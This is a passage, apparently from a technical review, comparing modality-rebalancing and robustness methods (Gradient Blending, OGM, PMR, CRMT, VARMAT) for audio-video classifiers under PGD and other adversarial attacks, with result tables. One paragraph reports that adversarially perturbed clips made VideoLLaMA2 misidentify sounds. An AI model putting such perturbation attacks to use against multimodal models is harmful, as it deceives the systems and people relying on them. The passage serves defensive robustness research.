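In an invented example, ΔG is 0.4 for audio, 0.5 for video and 0.6 for the fused network, and ΔO is 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5. GB then assigns weights of 0.19, 0.62 and 0.19. Video gets the most weight because it overfits least, but GB does not measure whether video is the neglected input. On Kinetics, GB reached 74.7% with fixed weights and 75.8% with weights recomputed during training, compared with 72.6% for the frames-only network.

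### On-the-fly Gradient Modulation

OGM keeps the single fused loss and slows down the encoder that is ahead. Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, split the classifier into its audio and video blocks and give each block half of the bias. This yields a rough prediction from each input alone. Let s be the probability that such a prediction assigns to the right class. For every batch of training examples i, OGM computes

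$$\rho_a = \frac{\sum_i s_i^{a}}{\sum_i s_i^{v}}, \qquad k_a = \begin{cases} 1-\tanh(\alpha\rho_a) & \text{if } \rho_a > 1\\ 1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and multiplies the audio encoder's gradient by k_a. The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and video has the same formula with the roles reversed.

If audio gives the right class an average probability of 0.6 and video gives it 0.2, then ρ_a is 3. The audio encoder then takes 71% of its normal step with α = 0.1 and less than 10% with α = 0.5. The formula is also discontinuous, so at α = 0.5 an encoder that is barely ahead already has its step cut to 54%.

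The video encoder's step does not change. Video benefits indirectly because audio learns slowly, so the fused prediction stays wrong for longer and leaves more error for video to learn from. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2024), an extended account of the method, reports that overall training slows down.

Training on small batches adds random variation to the gradient, and Peng and colleagues believe this variation helps a network generalise. Shrinking the gradient also shrinks the variation, so they add Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the original variation. Yang and colleagues tested the version with this noise.

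### Prototypical Modal Rebalance

In *PMR*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue that changing the size of a gradient is not enough. They tried enlarging the slower encoder's gradient on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips of actors expressing six emotions, but this helped less than OGM did. They also compared the direction of the gradient from the fused loss with the direction of the gradient from each input's own loss. The angle between the two grew sharply during training, so a larger step would have taken the slower encoder further in a poor direction.

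PMR gives the slow encoder a target that doesn't involve the other input. For each class k and modality, it averages the encoder's features over training examples of that class. The average c_k is the class's prototype. An example with features z then gets class probabilities from its distances to the prototypes:

$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\|z-c_k\|_2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|z-c_j\|_2}}.$$

The prototype loss is the negative logarithm of the right class's probability, and minimising it pulls examples towards their own prototype and away from the others. PMR compares the two encoders by the probabilities they assign in this way. If ρ is the faster encoder's total divided by the slower one's, the training loss is

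$$L = L_{\text{fused}} + \alpha \min(\rho-1,\,1)\,L_{\text{proto}},$$

where L_proto covers only the slower encoder. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, ρ − 1 is 2, so the cap of 1 applies. For the first few epochs, PMR also rewards the faster encoder for spreading its probability over several classes, which keeps it from settling too early. Since the method needs only the encoders' features, it works with classifiers that nobody can split into an audio block and a video block.

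GB and PMR should raise ζ, the neglected input's margin in the bound, because both train that input's encoder directly to separate the classes. But none of the three methods' formulas includes τ, the limit on how fast that margin can change. An encoder can even lower the prototype loss by scaling up all its features, which raises τ along with the margin. GB's separate classifiers allow an encoder to lower its loss in a similar way.

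### Results on three datasets

Yang and colleagues used ResNet18 encoders, a standard image network with 18 layers, on three datasets:

- **Kinetics-Sounds:** about 22,000 ten-second clips in 31 classes (their version is slightly different from the one described earlier), with audio and three video frames per clip.
- **UCF101:** 13,320 videos in 101 classes of human action, with one colour frame and ten frames of optical flow per video. The encoders were pre-trained.
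- **VGGSound:** over 180,000 clips in 309 classes, with audio and one video frame per clip.

The two joint attacks, PGD and the single-step fast gradient method (FGM), had a shared ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Joint training | GB | OGM | PMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-Sounds, clean | 64.3 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 68.9 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, PGD | 26.8 | 34.4 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
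| UCF101, clean | 74.2 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| UCF101, PGD | 43.1 | 20.5 | 37.7 | 29.2 |
| VGGSound, clean | 49.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| VGGSound, PGD | 5.6 | 17.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, GB's gain under attack is larger than its gain on clean data, so the gain under attack isn't just a by-product of a better classifier. The GB model kept 49% of its clean accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for the jointly trained model. On VGGSound, GB tripled accuracy under attack. These are still weak defences, since multimodal adversarial training reached 50.7% accuracy in the same Kinetics-Sounds test.

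The pattern is reversed on UCF101. GB has the highest clean accuracy of the four methods but less than half the PGD accuracy of joint training, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have chosen the most vulnerable model.

OGM made little difference on Kinetics-Sounds. A gain of 0.2 points is about four clips on a test set of 1,900, the size Peng and colleagues used, and Yang and colleagues give one figure per test with no spread across runs. PMR's clean gain there may not be reliable either. Yang and colleagues found a gain of 4.6 points, but *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (Xu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) lists 65.01% for PMR and 64.97% for plain concatenation, a gain of only 0.04 points. It lists 67.31% for GB.

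### Less reliance on audio, but almost the same exposure

On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang and colleagues also removed or attacked one input at a time, with an attack budget of 1.0. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Test | Joint training | GB | OGM | PMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video missing | 48.0 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| Audio missing | 23.0 | 43.0 | 20.7 | 31.5 |
| *Difference* | *25.0* | *5.3* | *25.6* | *16.9* |
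| PGD on video | 61.6 | 65.6 | 62.4 | 64.9 |
| PGD on audio | 11.0 | 15.7 | 11.6 | 15.2 |
| *Difference* | *50.6* | *49.9* | *50.8* | *49.7* |

GB nearly eliminated the imbalance as measured by the removal test. Accuracy without audio rose by 20 points, and removing audio now lowers accuracy only slightly more than removing video. But accuracy under an attack on audio rose by less than 5 points, and the difference in accuracy between attacks on audio and attacks on video barely changed. An attacker would still choose audio and succeed most of the time, even though the removal results suggest that it is no longer the weak point.

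Worst single-source accuracy improved from 11.0% to 15.7% with GB and to 15.2% with PMR. Accuracy under the video attack rose too, so neither method merely made video the easiest target. There is still a hint of the trade-off, because the video attack lowered the jointly trained model's accuracy by 2.7 points from its clean level and the GB model's by 4.8. This would fit a model that now relies more on video. The OGM results provide little evidence about the effect of rebalancing, because the removal test shows that OGM didn't rebalance the model.

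Yang and colleagues attribute GB's success to the larger margins that its separate losses produce. They don't explain why the results under removal and attack differ so much, but their bound suggests a reason. Removing audio takes away its contribution to the right class's lead, whereas an attack can make that contribution strongly negative. Suppose audio normally adds 4 points to the lead, an attack can lower that by 10 to −6, and rebalancing raises video's contribution from −0.5 to 1.5. With audio missing, rebalancing raises the lead from −0.5 to 1.5, and the prediction becomes correct. With audio under attack, it raises the lead from −6.5 to −4.5, and the prediction stays wrong. Video would have to contribute more than 6 points to keep the prediction correct under this attack.

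The measured accuracies are consistent with this account. The GB model classified 43.0% of clips correctly with no audio and 15.7% with attacked audio, so attacked audio was worse than none for at least 27% of clips. Better video training doesn't prevent this as long as audio's vulnerability indicator, its weight times τ, stays high. Yang and colleagues estimated the indicators for the jointly trained model and found audio much more vulnerable than video.

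The benefits of rebalancing also depended on the kind of perturbation. With random Gaussian noise on both inputs, joint training scored 52.5%, OGM 52.7%, PMR 48.0% and GB 46.2%. GB and PMR did better than joint training under PGD but worse under noise. One possible explanation is that the jointly trained model mostly ignored video, so noise in the video did it little harm. Under another attack, which shifts the fused features instead of targeting the prediction, PMR did best of the three rebalancing methods with 45.5%, against 34.0% for joint training.

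### Why UCF101 might differ

Yang and colleagues offer no explanation for the drop on UCF101, so what follows is inference.

On UCF101, the neglected input may have been the more fragile one. Rebalancing on Kinetics-Sounds had the advantage of shifting reliance towards video, which was far harder to attack at the same budget. If rebalancing on UCF101 instead shifted reliance towards the more fragile input, the bound predicts that the model could become easier to attack, as in the worked example where more weight on video shrank the radius. Single-source attacks could test this, but Yang and colleagues report none for UCF101, so worst single-source accuracy there is unknown. It may not have fallen as far as accuracy under the joint attack, because a weighting that helps against one kind of attack can hurt against the other.

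Another possibility is that the methods made the encoders more sensitive. The gap between FGM and PGD gives some support for this. When many small steps do much more damage than one large step, the model's score usually curves sharply near the input, so its gradient there is a poor guide to how fast the margin can fall. On UCF101, accuracy was lower under PGD than under FGM by 7.5 points for joint training, 11.5 for OGM, 16.3 for PMR and 22.7 for GB. Joint training also had the highest accuracy under PGD, followed by OGM, PMR and GB. On Kinetics-Sounds, the gap was under 3 points for all four.

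Pre-training may contribute. Among the ResNet18 encoders in the main tests, Yang and colleagues describe only those for UCF101 as pre-trained. In a separate experiment on UCF101 with three inputs (colour frames, optical flow and the differences between frames), they compared encoders trained from scratch with pre-trained ones. Joint training from scratch scored 44.9% on clean data and 39.6% under PGD. With pre-trained encoders, it scored 83.1% on clean data but only 24.7% under attack. So the features that help most on clean data can be much easier to disrupt. But pre-training can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline in the main UCF101 test had it too. It would have to interact with rebalancing, for example if GB's separate losses made each encoder rely more on such features.

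The baseline's 43.1% could also overstate its robustness, if gradient masking kept PGD from finding the worst perturbations. A stronger attack might narrow the gap between joint training and the rebalanced models, although 22.6 points is a large gap to close.

### Rebalancing research since 2025

Rebalancing methods are still mostly tested without attacks. In nine papers from 2025 and 2026 that propose new methods, the main comparisons include no gradient-based attack. Six of these papers score the methods on clean data, by accuracy, F1 or similar measures: *AIM* (2025); *Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025); *PDMP* (2026); *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026); and the papers by Xiong and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues also report the accuracy of each input alone.

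The other three papers add degraded data. *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026) hides part of one input during training. Its method raised accuracy on CREMA-D by 2.2 points when only 20% of the training clips had audio. Zhang and Zhang use noise and missing inputs. Xu and colleagues add Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, which they call attacks even though they don't optimise it against the model.

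Testing a model with random noise is a poor substitute for attacking it. A colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. If a model's score is roughly linear near the input, random noise typically shifts the score by only about 1/√150,000, or 1/388, as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. A model can therefore classify a visibly grainy picture correctly and still fail on a change that nobody would notice. The two tests can even rank models differently, as the opposite results for GB under noise and under PGD on Kinetics-Sounds show.

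Researchers who run attacks tend to study other defences. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) tests new attacks on Kinetics-Sounds against five defences, including adversarial training and Yang and colleagues' method, but not GB, OGM or PMR. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) runs PGD on each modality separately, but its method is a form of adversarial training.

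Newer results on clean data show that rebalancing can go too far. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* reports that OGM raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 61.59% to 69.14% but lowered it on Kinetics-Sounds, where the imbalance was small in that set-up, from 79.05% to 77.25%. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) varied the settings of many rebalancing methods and measured the remaining imbalance with Shapley values. Accuracy rose as the imbalance shrank, then levelled off before the inputs contributed equally, probably because a model forced to treat its inputs equally makes too little use of the more informative one. Equal contributions are therefore a doubtful target even without an attacker.

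Zhang and Zhang's estimates of certified radius come closest to a recent robustness test. They cover GMML, a later rebalancing method that weights gradients somewhat like OGM and also constrains their ℓ2 norm. On Kinetics-Sounds, GMML's mean margin over the best rival class was 2.41, compared with 1.82 for plain training. Its estimated Lipschitz constants were lower, at 6.52 instead of 8.74 for audio and 5.18 instead of 6.31 for video. The larger margin and lower constants together raised the estimated radius from 0.073 to 0.126. This suggests that rebalancing need not make encoders more sensitive, and that a method can improve the margin and τ together. But the Lipschitz estimates are lower bounds, and Zhang and Zhang didn't attack the models to check them.

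## Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training on sound and video

None of the three rebalancing methods accounts for τ. Yang and colleagues designed a fourth method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), around the margin bound. CRMT first trains the encoders to enlarge the smaller margin, then freezes them and reweights the inputs to raise the certified radius. On Kinetics-Sounds, it raised accuracy under an attack on audio from 11.0% to 32.7%, and adding adversarial training raised it to 46.4%. On UCF101 and VGGSound, however, adversarial training did almost as well without CRMT as with it.

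### Separating the weights from the margins

In an ordinary fusion network, the audio margin ζ and the audio weight c for a pair of classes, such as "violin" and "guitar", both depend on the difference between the two classes' vectors in the classifier. A training step that improves the margin therefore also changes the weight. Moving the violin vector also changes both quantities for every other pair that includes violin. Enlarging one input's margin while reducing its weight can require opposite changes to the same classifier parameters.

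CRMT gives the two jobs to different parameters. Within each modality m, every class k has a vector w_k of length 1, and all these vectors are at right angles to one another. A separate number a_k sets how much that modality counts towards class k. The score for class k is

$$h_k(x) = a_k^{(1)} s_k^{(1)} + a_k^{(2)} s_k^{(2)} + b_k, \qquad s_k^{(m)} = w_k^{(m)} \cdot \phi_m(x_m).$$

The distance between any two class vectors is now always √2, so training can change an input's weight only through the a's. Each class has its own pair of a's, so a model can rely on sound to recognise a violin and on the picture to recognise something quiet. With 31 classes and two inputs, there are 62 a's.

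The arrangement also saves computation. The original bound needs a Lipschitz constant for the margin between each pair of classes, which comes to 465 constants per input for 31 classes and 47,586 for VGGSound's 309. CRMT's version needs one constant τ_k for each class score, so 31 or 309. For true class y and rival j, the joint radius becomes

$$R = \frac{\sum_m \big(a_y^{(m)} s_y^{(m)} - a_j^{(m)} s_j^{(m)}\big) + b_y - b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_m \big(a_y^{(m)}\tau_y^{(m)} + a_j^{(m)}\tau_j^{(m)}\big)^2}}.$$

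The resulting bound is looser. The denominator assumes that one perturbation can lower the correct class's score and raise the rival's, both as fast as possible, but it can't fully do both when the vectors are at right angles. If the two classes have equal weights and each score can move as fast as the encoder's features can, the formula gives a radius at least √2 times smaller than necessary.

In practice, the encoder's output size also limits the number of classes. An encoder with 512 output features, such as ResNet18, allows at most 512 vectors at right angles to one another, so it could handle VGGSound but not a dataset with a thousand classes.

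### Step 1: enlarging the smaller margin

Step 1 trains everything, including the a's, on the usual cross-entropy loss plus a term L₁ multiplied by a constant. For one training example, L₁ is

$$L_1 = \log \sum_{m} \sum_{k \ne y} e^{-\left(s_y^{(m)} - s_k^{(m)}\right)}.$$

Each exponent is the lead that one modality alone gives the right class over one other class. Small leads produce the largest terms, so lowering L₁ mainly means raising the smallest lead.

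Suppose there is a single rival, audio leads by 4 and video leads by 1. The two terms are e⁻⁴ = 0.018 and e⁻¹ = 0.368, and the video encoder receives 95% of the gradient from L₁. Cross-entropy treats the same example very differently. If the a's are all 1, the total lead is 5, the probability on the wrong class is 0.7%, and both encoders get almost no gradient. L₁ thus keeps the video encoder learning from clips that audio has already mastered, which is also what Gradient Blending's separate losses do. (One intermediate formula in Yang and colleagues' appendix has the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, which would reward the stronger input. The final loss is correct.)

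Because of the logarithm, the gradient doesn't shrink as the leads grow. If they grow from 4 and 1 to 14 and 11, video still gets 95% of the gradient, and the total gradient is just as large. An encoder can therefore keep lowering L₁ by scaling up its features, with no gain in robustness, as with PMR's prototype loss. Fixing the length of the class vectors prevents the classifier from inflating the margin in this way, but the encoders still can.

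### Step 2: raising the bound

Step 2 is the part of CRMT that takes fragility into account. It freezes the encoders and class vectors and adjusts only the a's to maximise R averaged over the training examples. If the audio score for some class changes quickly with the audio, its τ is large, and lowering its weight may raise R by shrinking the denominator more than the numerator.

But with the encoders frozen, step 2 can only work around a large τ, not reduce it. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* instead regularises each modality's vulnerability while the encoders are still training.

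Step 2 also maximises the joint radius, which sometimes reduces the smaller single-source radius. If each modality has one weight and one τ for all classes, CRMT's formula has the same form as the original bound. In the earlier worked example, step 2 would then lower video's relative weight r from 0.25 to 0.144, which would give even more weight to the preferred input and make the worst single-source attack slightly easier. So step 2 evens out the inputs only in some cases, depending on which of them is fragile.

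### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues tested the parts of the procedure separately on UCF101. Orthogonal class vectors alone did not improve robustness, but adding either step did, mostly against larger perturbations, and the full procedure did best. Orthogonality evidently helps only by making the two steps possible.

They also compared the inputs' vulnerability indicators for each pair of classes. Step 1 made the indicators more even, and combining it with step 2 evened them out the most. Step 2 alone helped only marginally, which makes sense because a few dozen or a few hundred weights can't make up for an encoder that has learned little.

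Yang and colleagues report that repeating the two steps improves robustness but that one round is enough in practice. Their figures are not quite consistent. After four rounds, the UCF101 model scored 46.6% under a single-step attack (FGM) of size 0.4. The main results list 51.5% for CRMT under the same kind of attack at size 0.5, which should lower the score more. Either the extra rounds reduced robustness or the set-ups differed.

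The four-round results also show that a single-step attack is a poor test at large perturbation sizes. Accuracy was 39.2% at size 1.0 and still 36.3% at size 3.0. Tripling the allowed size should lower accuracy by more than that, but one long step probably overshoots the perturbations that do the most harm.

### Attacks on sound and on video

The natural baseline for CRMT is multimodal adversarial training, which trains the fusion network on perturbed sound and video and can also be combined with CRMT. The table shows percent accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds. The joint attack has a shared budget of 0.5, and attacks on a single input have a budget of 1.0.

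| Test | Joint training | Adversarial training | CRMT | CRMT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.3 | 65.6 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| PGD on both inputs | 26.8 | 50.7 | 46.8 | 60.2 |
| PGD on video | 61.6 | 63.2 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| PGD on audio | **11.0** | **36.9** | **32.7** | **46.4** |
| Video missing | 48.0 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 54.7 |
| Audio missing | 23.0 | 26.2 | 59.1 | 62.6 |

Bold marks the worst single-source accuracy, which for all four models is the accuracy under the attack on audio. CRMT raised it by 21.7 points over joint training, compared with 4.7 points for Gradient Blending. Adversarial training alone raised it more than CRMT did, although its clean accuracy was 10 points lower. On these numbers, adversarial training would be a better choice than CRMT for someone who cared about the worst attack and could use only one of them, but using both is better still.

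CRMT training shifted the model from relying more on audio to relying slightly more on video, as measured by removing each input, but the model remained more vulnerable to attacks on audio. Its accuracy is 56.0% without video and 59.1% without audio. An attack on audio leaves it with 32.7% accuracy, while an attack on video leaves it with 68.2%. A tester who used the removal results to decide which input to defend would therefore choose video, even though attacks on audio do more damage.

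Adversarial training more than tripled accuracy under the audio attack but left the imbalance largely in place. Accuracy without audio rose only from 23.0% to 26.2%, and Yang and colleagues' feature plots show that the video encoder still separates the classes less well than the audio encoder. On the same dataset, Gradient Blending removed most of the imbalance but left the model about as vulnerable to attack. Either robustness or balance can therefore improve substantially with little change in the other.

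Yang and colleagues' results for two other methods support the same conclusion. Uni-Modal Ensemble with Missing Modality Adaptation, a method for coping with absent inputs, scored 53.3% without video and 46.7% without audio. Robust Multi-Task Learning was much more lopsided, at 50.2% and 29.9%, but it did better under the joint PGD attack, with 34.5% against 31.3%.

#### Where the combined gain comes from

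Adding CRMT to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 10.6 points and accuracy under the audio attack by 9.5 points. The audio attack lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 28.7 points and the combined model's by 29.8. The joint attack lowered accuracy by 14.9 and 16.0 points, respectively. Adding CRMT therefore made the classifier more accurate, but these attacks did about as much damage as before.

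This is still a real gain, because the extra clips that a better classifier gets right need not stay right under attack. But it suggests that CRMT mostly taught the network more about the video and did little to make the adversarially trained network harder to disturb. The results for the individual inputs are consistent with this. An attack on video lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in the adversarially trained model and 6.4 in the combined model, as expected if the combined model uses video more. Yang and colleagues conclude that CRMT significantly narrows the difference between attacks on the two inputs, but at a budget of 1.0 the difference fell only from 26.3 to 23.4 points. The 4.0-point increase in damage from video attacks is larger than that entire fall.

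CRMT without adversarial training made the audio attack itself less effective. The attack lowered the jointly trained model's score by 53.3 points and the CRMT model's by 43.1.

The combined model still classifies fewer clips correctly when an attacker has perturbed the audio (46.4%) than when the audio is missing (62.6%), so at least 16% of all clips are misclassified under attack but would be classified correctly without the audio. The adversarially trained model does better with perturbed audio (36.9%) than with none (26.2%), because it makes so little use of the video.

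It is unclear why audio remains so much easier to attack. The audio encoder may have a larger τ, which neither step reduces, or a budget of 1.0 may allow more tampering with sound than with video.

Two further tests perturbed both inputs in other ways. Under random noise, the model combining CRMT with adversarial training reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 52.4% for adversarial training alone and 52.5% for joint training, so adversarial training alone did not help. Under an attack that shifts the fused features, accuracy was 58.8% for adversarial training, 55.6% for CRMT and 68.9% for the combination.

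### Smaller gains on UCF101 and VGGSound

Kinetics-Sounds turned out to be the favourable case. These are the results, in percent, for the other two datasets:

| Test | Joint training | Adversarial training | CRMT | CRMT with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101, clean | 74.2 | 72.8 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| UCF101, joint PGD | 43.1 | 59.8 | 43.3 | 60.2 |
| VGGSound, clean | 49.6 | 50.9 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
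| VGGSound, joint PGD | 5.6 | 40.9 | 12.4 | 41.4 |

CRMT increased the joint PGD accuracy of adversarial training by 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 0.4 on UCF101 and 0.5 on VGGSound. VGGSound has 13,954 test clips, so half a point is about 70 clips, roughly the sampling error of a single measurement. Yang and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so both of the small gains could be due to chance. The method also raised clean accuracy by about 3 points on each dataset, but on UCF101 and VGGSound almost none of that gain remained under attack.

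By itself, CRMT had mixed results. On UCF101, it matched the robustness of joint training and improved clean accuracy by 4.7 points. By contrast, the three earlier rebalancing methods all made the UCF101 model easier to attack. On VGGSound, CRMT reached 12.4%, more than twice the figure for joint training, but Gradient Blending reached 17.4% without using the bound.

Yang and colleagues also combined CRMT with mixup, which trains a network on blends of two examples. On Kinetics-Sounds, adding CRMT raised PGD accuracy from 32.7% with mixup alone to 49.1%. On UCF101, mixup alone scored 19.2%, well below ordinary joint training, and adding CRMT left it at 19.1%. CRMT apparently can't repair encoders that a training method has made fragile.

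The results may differ between datasets because Kinetics-Sounds had more imbalance to correct. CRMT improved clean accuracy over joint training by 11.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds, 4.7 on UCF101 and 3.0 on VGGSound, and Gradient Blending's gains followed the same order. The VGGSound models used a single frame per clip, so the video encoder may have had little more to learn. But this remains a guess, because Yang and colleagues don't report removal tests for UCF101 or VGGSound. They also don't report single-source attacks on the main models for these datasets, so worst single-source accuracy is unknown.

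### Other encoders and earlier fusion

The derivation assumes that each encoder receives only its own input. Yang and colleagues tried CRMT on several other networks, some of which break this assumption. Each table cell gives the baseline accuracy in percent, then the accuracy with CRMT.

| Network and dataset | Clean | Joint PGD | Audio missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 for both inputs, Kinetics-Sounds | 64.2 → 74.4 | 28.6 → 47.5 | 24.7 → 57.1 |
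| ResNet18 for video and a transformer for audio, Kinetics-Sounds | 55.4 → 58.1 | 21.0 → 27.1 | 27.0 → 35.4 |
| Intermediate fusion, Kinetics-Sounds | 66.9 → 67.4 | 32.1 → 33.6 | 20.3 → 31.7 |
| Pre-trained multimodal transformer, Kinetics-Sounds | 67.9 → 74.1 | 8.7 → 20.8 | not reported |
| Three inputs trained from scratch, UCF101 | 44.9 → 56.4 | 39.6 → 43.1 | no audio input |

A deeper version of the same encoder makes no difference to the result. Gains are smaller when the audio encoder is a transformer.

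The intermediate-fusion network uses the Multi-Modal Transfer Module to pass information between the audio and video branches partway through. CRMT improved the network's accuracy by 11 points without audio, but by only 1.5 points under PGD and less than 0.1 under the single-step attack. This fits the extended bound, in which an attack on audio also does damage through the video branch, so strengthening that branch gives less protection.

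Yang and colleagues applied only step 1 to a multimodal transformer trained from scratch on VGGSound, because both inputs affect every token and the weights in step 2 lose their meaning. Accuracy under joint PGD attacks rose from 32.6% to 34.0%. Under attacks on a single input, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% for audio and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% for video. Audio remained the easier target, so worst-case accuracy under these attacks improved by less than one percentage point.

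The pre-trained transformer's relative gain is large, but its 20.8% is still below the 26.8% that an undefended pair of ResNet18 encoders reached in the main test. Pre-training also left little room for CRMT to improve results in the experiment with three inputs. With pre-trained encoders, CRMT reached 85.1% on clean UCF101 data but only 26.2% under PGD, well below the 43.1% it achieved when trained from scratch.

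### Accuracy under attack is not certified accuracy

"Certifiable" in the method's name refers to the bound that step 2 maximises. The figures in all these tables come from running FGM or PGD against the trained models, so they are upper limits on accuracy under the worst perturbation. Certified accuracy would require a valid upper bound on every τ, which step 2 doesn't need. If an estimate makes all the constants too small by the same factor, the best weights stay the same, but the resulting radius is no longer guaranteed.

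Wang, Fu and colleagues chose certification for MMCert because strong attacks tailored to individual defences have broken most of those tested only by experiment. They name adversarial training as the exception, so the combined model's results are more credible than those of CRMT alone, whose apparent robustness comes from a changed loss and reweighted inputs.

One worry about CRMT alone is that L₁ rewards ever larger margins. When the margin is very large, the cross-entropy loss is nearly flat, so PGD can have too little usable gradient even if the model is no safer. An attack on the difference between the scores would avoid the flat part of the loss and be a fairer test.

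### A second group's test

At least one outside group has tested CRMT. In *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues compared it with several other defences on Kinetics-Sounds, using new attacks designed for sound and video. They also found a modality preference opposite to the one Yang and colleagues had reported.

#### The preference runs the other way

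Zhang, Liang and colleagues trained a network on a 27-class version of Kinetics-Sounds, then hid up to 30% of the duration of each clip's audio, video or both. Hiding video lowered accuracy by 12.3 points more than hiding the same share of the audio. Their model therefore relied mainly on video, whereas removing audio had done far more damage to Yang and colleagues' jointly trained model.

The clips come from the same source, but much else differed, including the encoders. Zhang, Liang and colleagues describe using a VGG network for video and an AlexNet for audio in this test, instead of two ResNet18 encoders (a later passage of the paper swaps the two). VGG is deeper and usually more accurate than AlexNet, so the video encoder may simply have been better.

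This network also fuses its inputs differently. It adds the two encoders' features and applies one classifier to the sum, so both inputs share the same class vectors and c is equal for both. Any preference for one input must then come from the features, for instance because the video encoder produces larger margins. Hiding part of an input is also a milder test than removing all of it.

Modality preference is therefore a property of the trained model and can't be predicted from the dataset alone. CRMT had already provided a small example by reversing the preference on Yang and colleagues' own data. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multi-modal Model Performance with Adaptive Gradient Modulation*, found that jointly trained models typically have a preferred modality, but that it need not dominate the others. Anyone who wants to protect a model's weak input has to test that model,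 because another network may have a different preference on the same clips.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues attacked both inputs together and give no single-source results for the defended models, so we can't tell from their experiments whether video also became the easiest input to attack when the preference shifted to it.

#### A stronger joint attack

PGD treats a clip as one long list of numbers. The attack that Zhang, Liang and colleagues used against the defences also exploits two properties of audio-video data. Neighbouring moments of a clip resemble each other, so the attack is designed to disrupt whatever stays constant over time. Sound normally matches picture, so it is also designed to make the two encoders' features mismatch. Sound and video have separate perturbation budgets. The attack succeeded 95.2% of the time against eight undefended networks, which had different encoders and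 either added or concatenated features.

The researchers then attacked defended versions of all eight networks, with full access to each. The defences that included adversarial training did better than the rest by 10.9 points. CRMT combined with adversarial training came second, on average 2.28 points behind Zhang, Liang and colleagues' own method. That method shares perturbations between neighbouring frames to save time, and varies the difficulty of the attacks during training.

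Second place is a good result for CRMT because the winning method has the advantage of training on perturbations made with the same attack that the researchers used for testing. The gap of 2.28 points is also small. The test set was a tenth of the 15,516 clips, so the gap corresponds to about 35 clips per network. The gap was similar, at 2.2 points, on MIT-MUSIC, a collection of 685 videos of musical solos and duets. That is three of the roughly 137 test videos.

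The comparison between adversarial training with and without CRMT matters more for rebalancing. CRMT came second, improving on plain adversarial training under an attack that Yang and colleagues had never tried, which supports their result on Kinetics-Sounds. But Zhang, Liang and colleagues don't state in their text how large the improvement was.

Attacks made on small networks like these can also work against much larger models. Zhang, Liang and colleagues generated 100 perturbed clips using their conventional networks and gave them to VideoLLaMA2, a language model that takes sound and video as input. It misidentified the source of the sound in 74 of them. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that perturbing only the audio degrades three audio-video-language models. CRMT's second step has no direct counterpart for such models, because their attention layers mix the inputs long before the final prediction.

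## Penalising each input's gradient during adversarial training

CRMT can give fragile inputs less weight but can't make them less fragile. In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (March 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues try to do that with VARMAT, which adds a penalty to adversarial training based on how steeply the loss rises when each modality changes. On a sentiment dataset, VARMAT raised accuracy under a joint PGD attack by 4 to 13 points. But the attack changed the network's internal features rather than its raw inputs, and one VARMAT model scored below 10% in a separate test on raw inputs.

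### Estimating which input is easiest to attack

Let x_m be the features of modality m, and g_m the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. A small perturbation δ_m raises the loss by about g_m · δ_m. The attacker does best by pointing δ_m along the gradient, which gives a rise of ‖g_m‖ times the length of δ_m. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set that length relative to the features, at w_mλ‖x_m‖, where λ is the strength of the attack and w_m is the modality's share of the budget. The total rise is then roughly

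$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m \, v_m, \qquad v_m = \|g_m\|\,\|x_m\|, \qquad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

The product v_m is an estimate of vulnerability. It resembles the vulnerability indicator in the margin bound, but it measures only the slope of the loss at one point and doesn't bound how much the loss can change further away. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass.

An ordinary joint attack gives every modality the same share. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' attack divides each v_m by their total and turns the results into shares with a softmax,

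$$w_m = \frac{e^{\bar v_m / T}}{\sum_k e^{\bar v_k / T}}, \qquad \bar v_m = \frac{v_m}{\sum_k v_k}.$$

A low temperature T concentrates the budget on the most vulnerable modality, and a high T spreads it evenly. Suppose video accounts for 70% of the total vulnerability, text for 20% and audio for 10%. At T = 0.5, the setting in the main tests, video gets 60% of the budget, text 22% and audio 18%. Even if video accounted for all the vulnerability, it would get only 79%. The estimated ΔL is largest when the whole budget goes to the modality with the largest v_m, so splitting the budget this way makes the attack milder than the one that maximises the estimate.

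Shifting PGD's budget still lowered the scores of two adversarially trained models. One fell from 61.73% under ordinary PGD to 53.63%, and the other fell from 55.76% to 55.12%.

### The penalty and the missing feature norm

VARMAT trains on perturbed features x + δ and adds a penalty on the gradients at the clean features:

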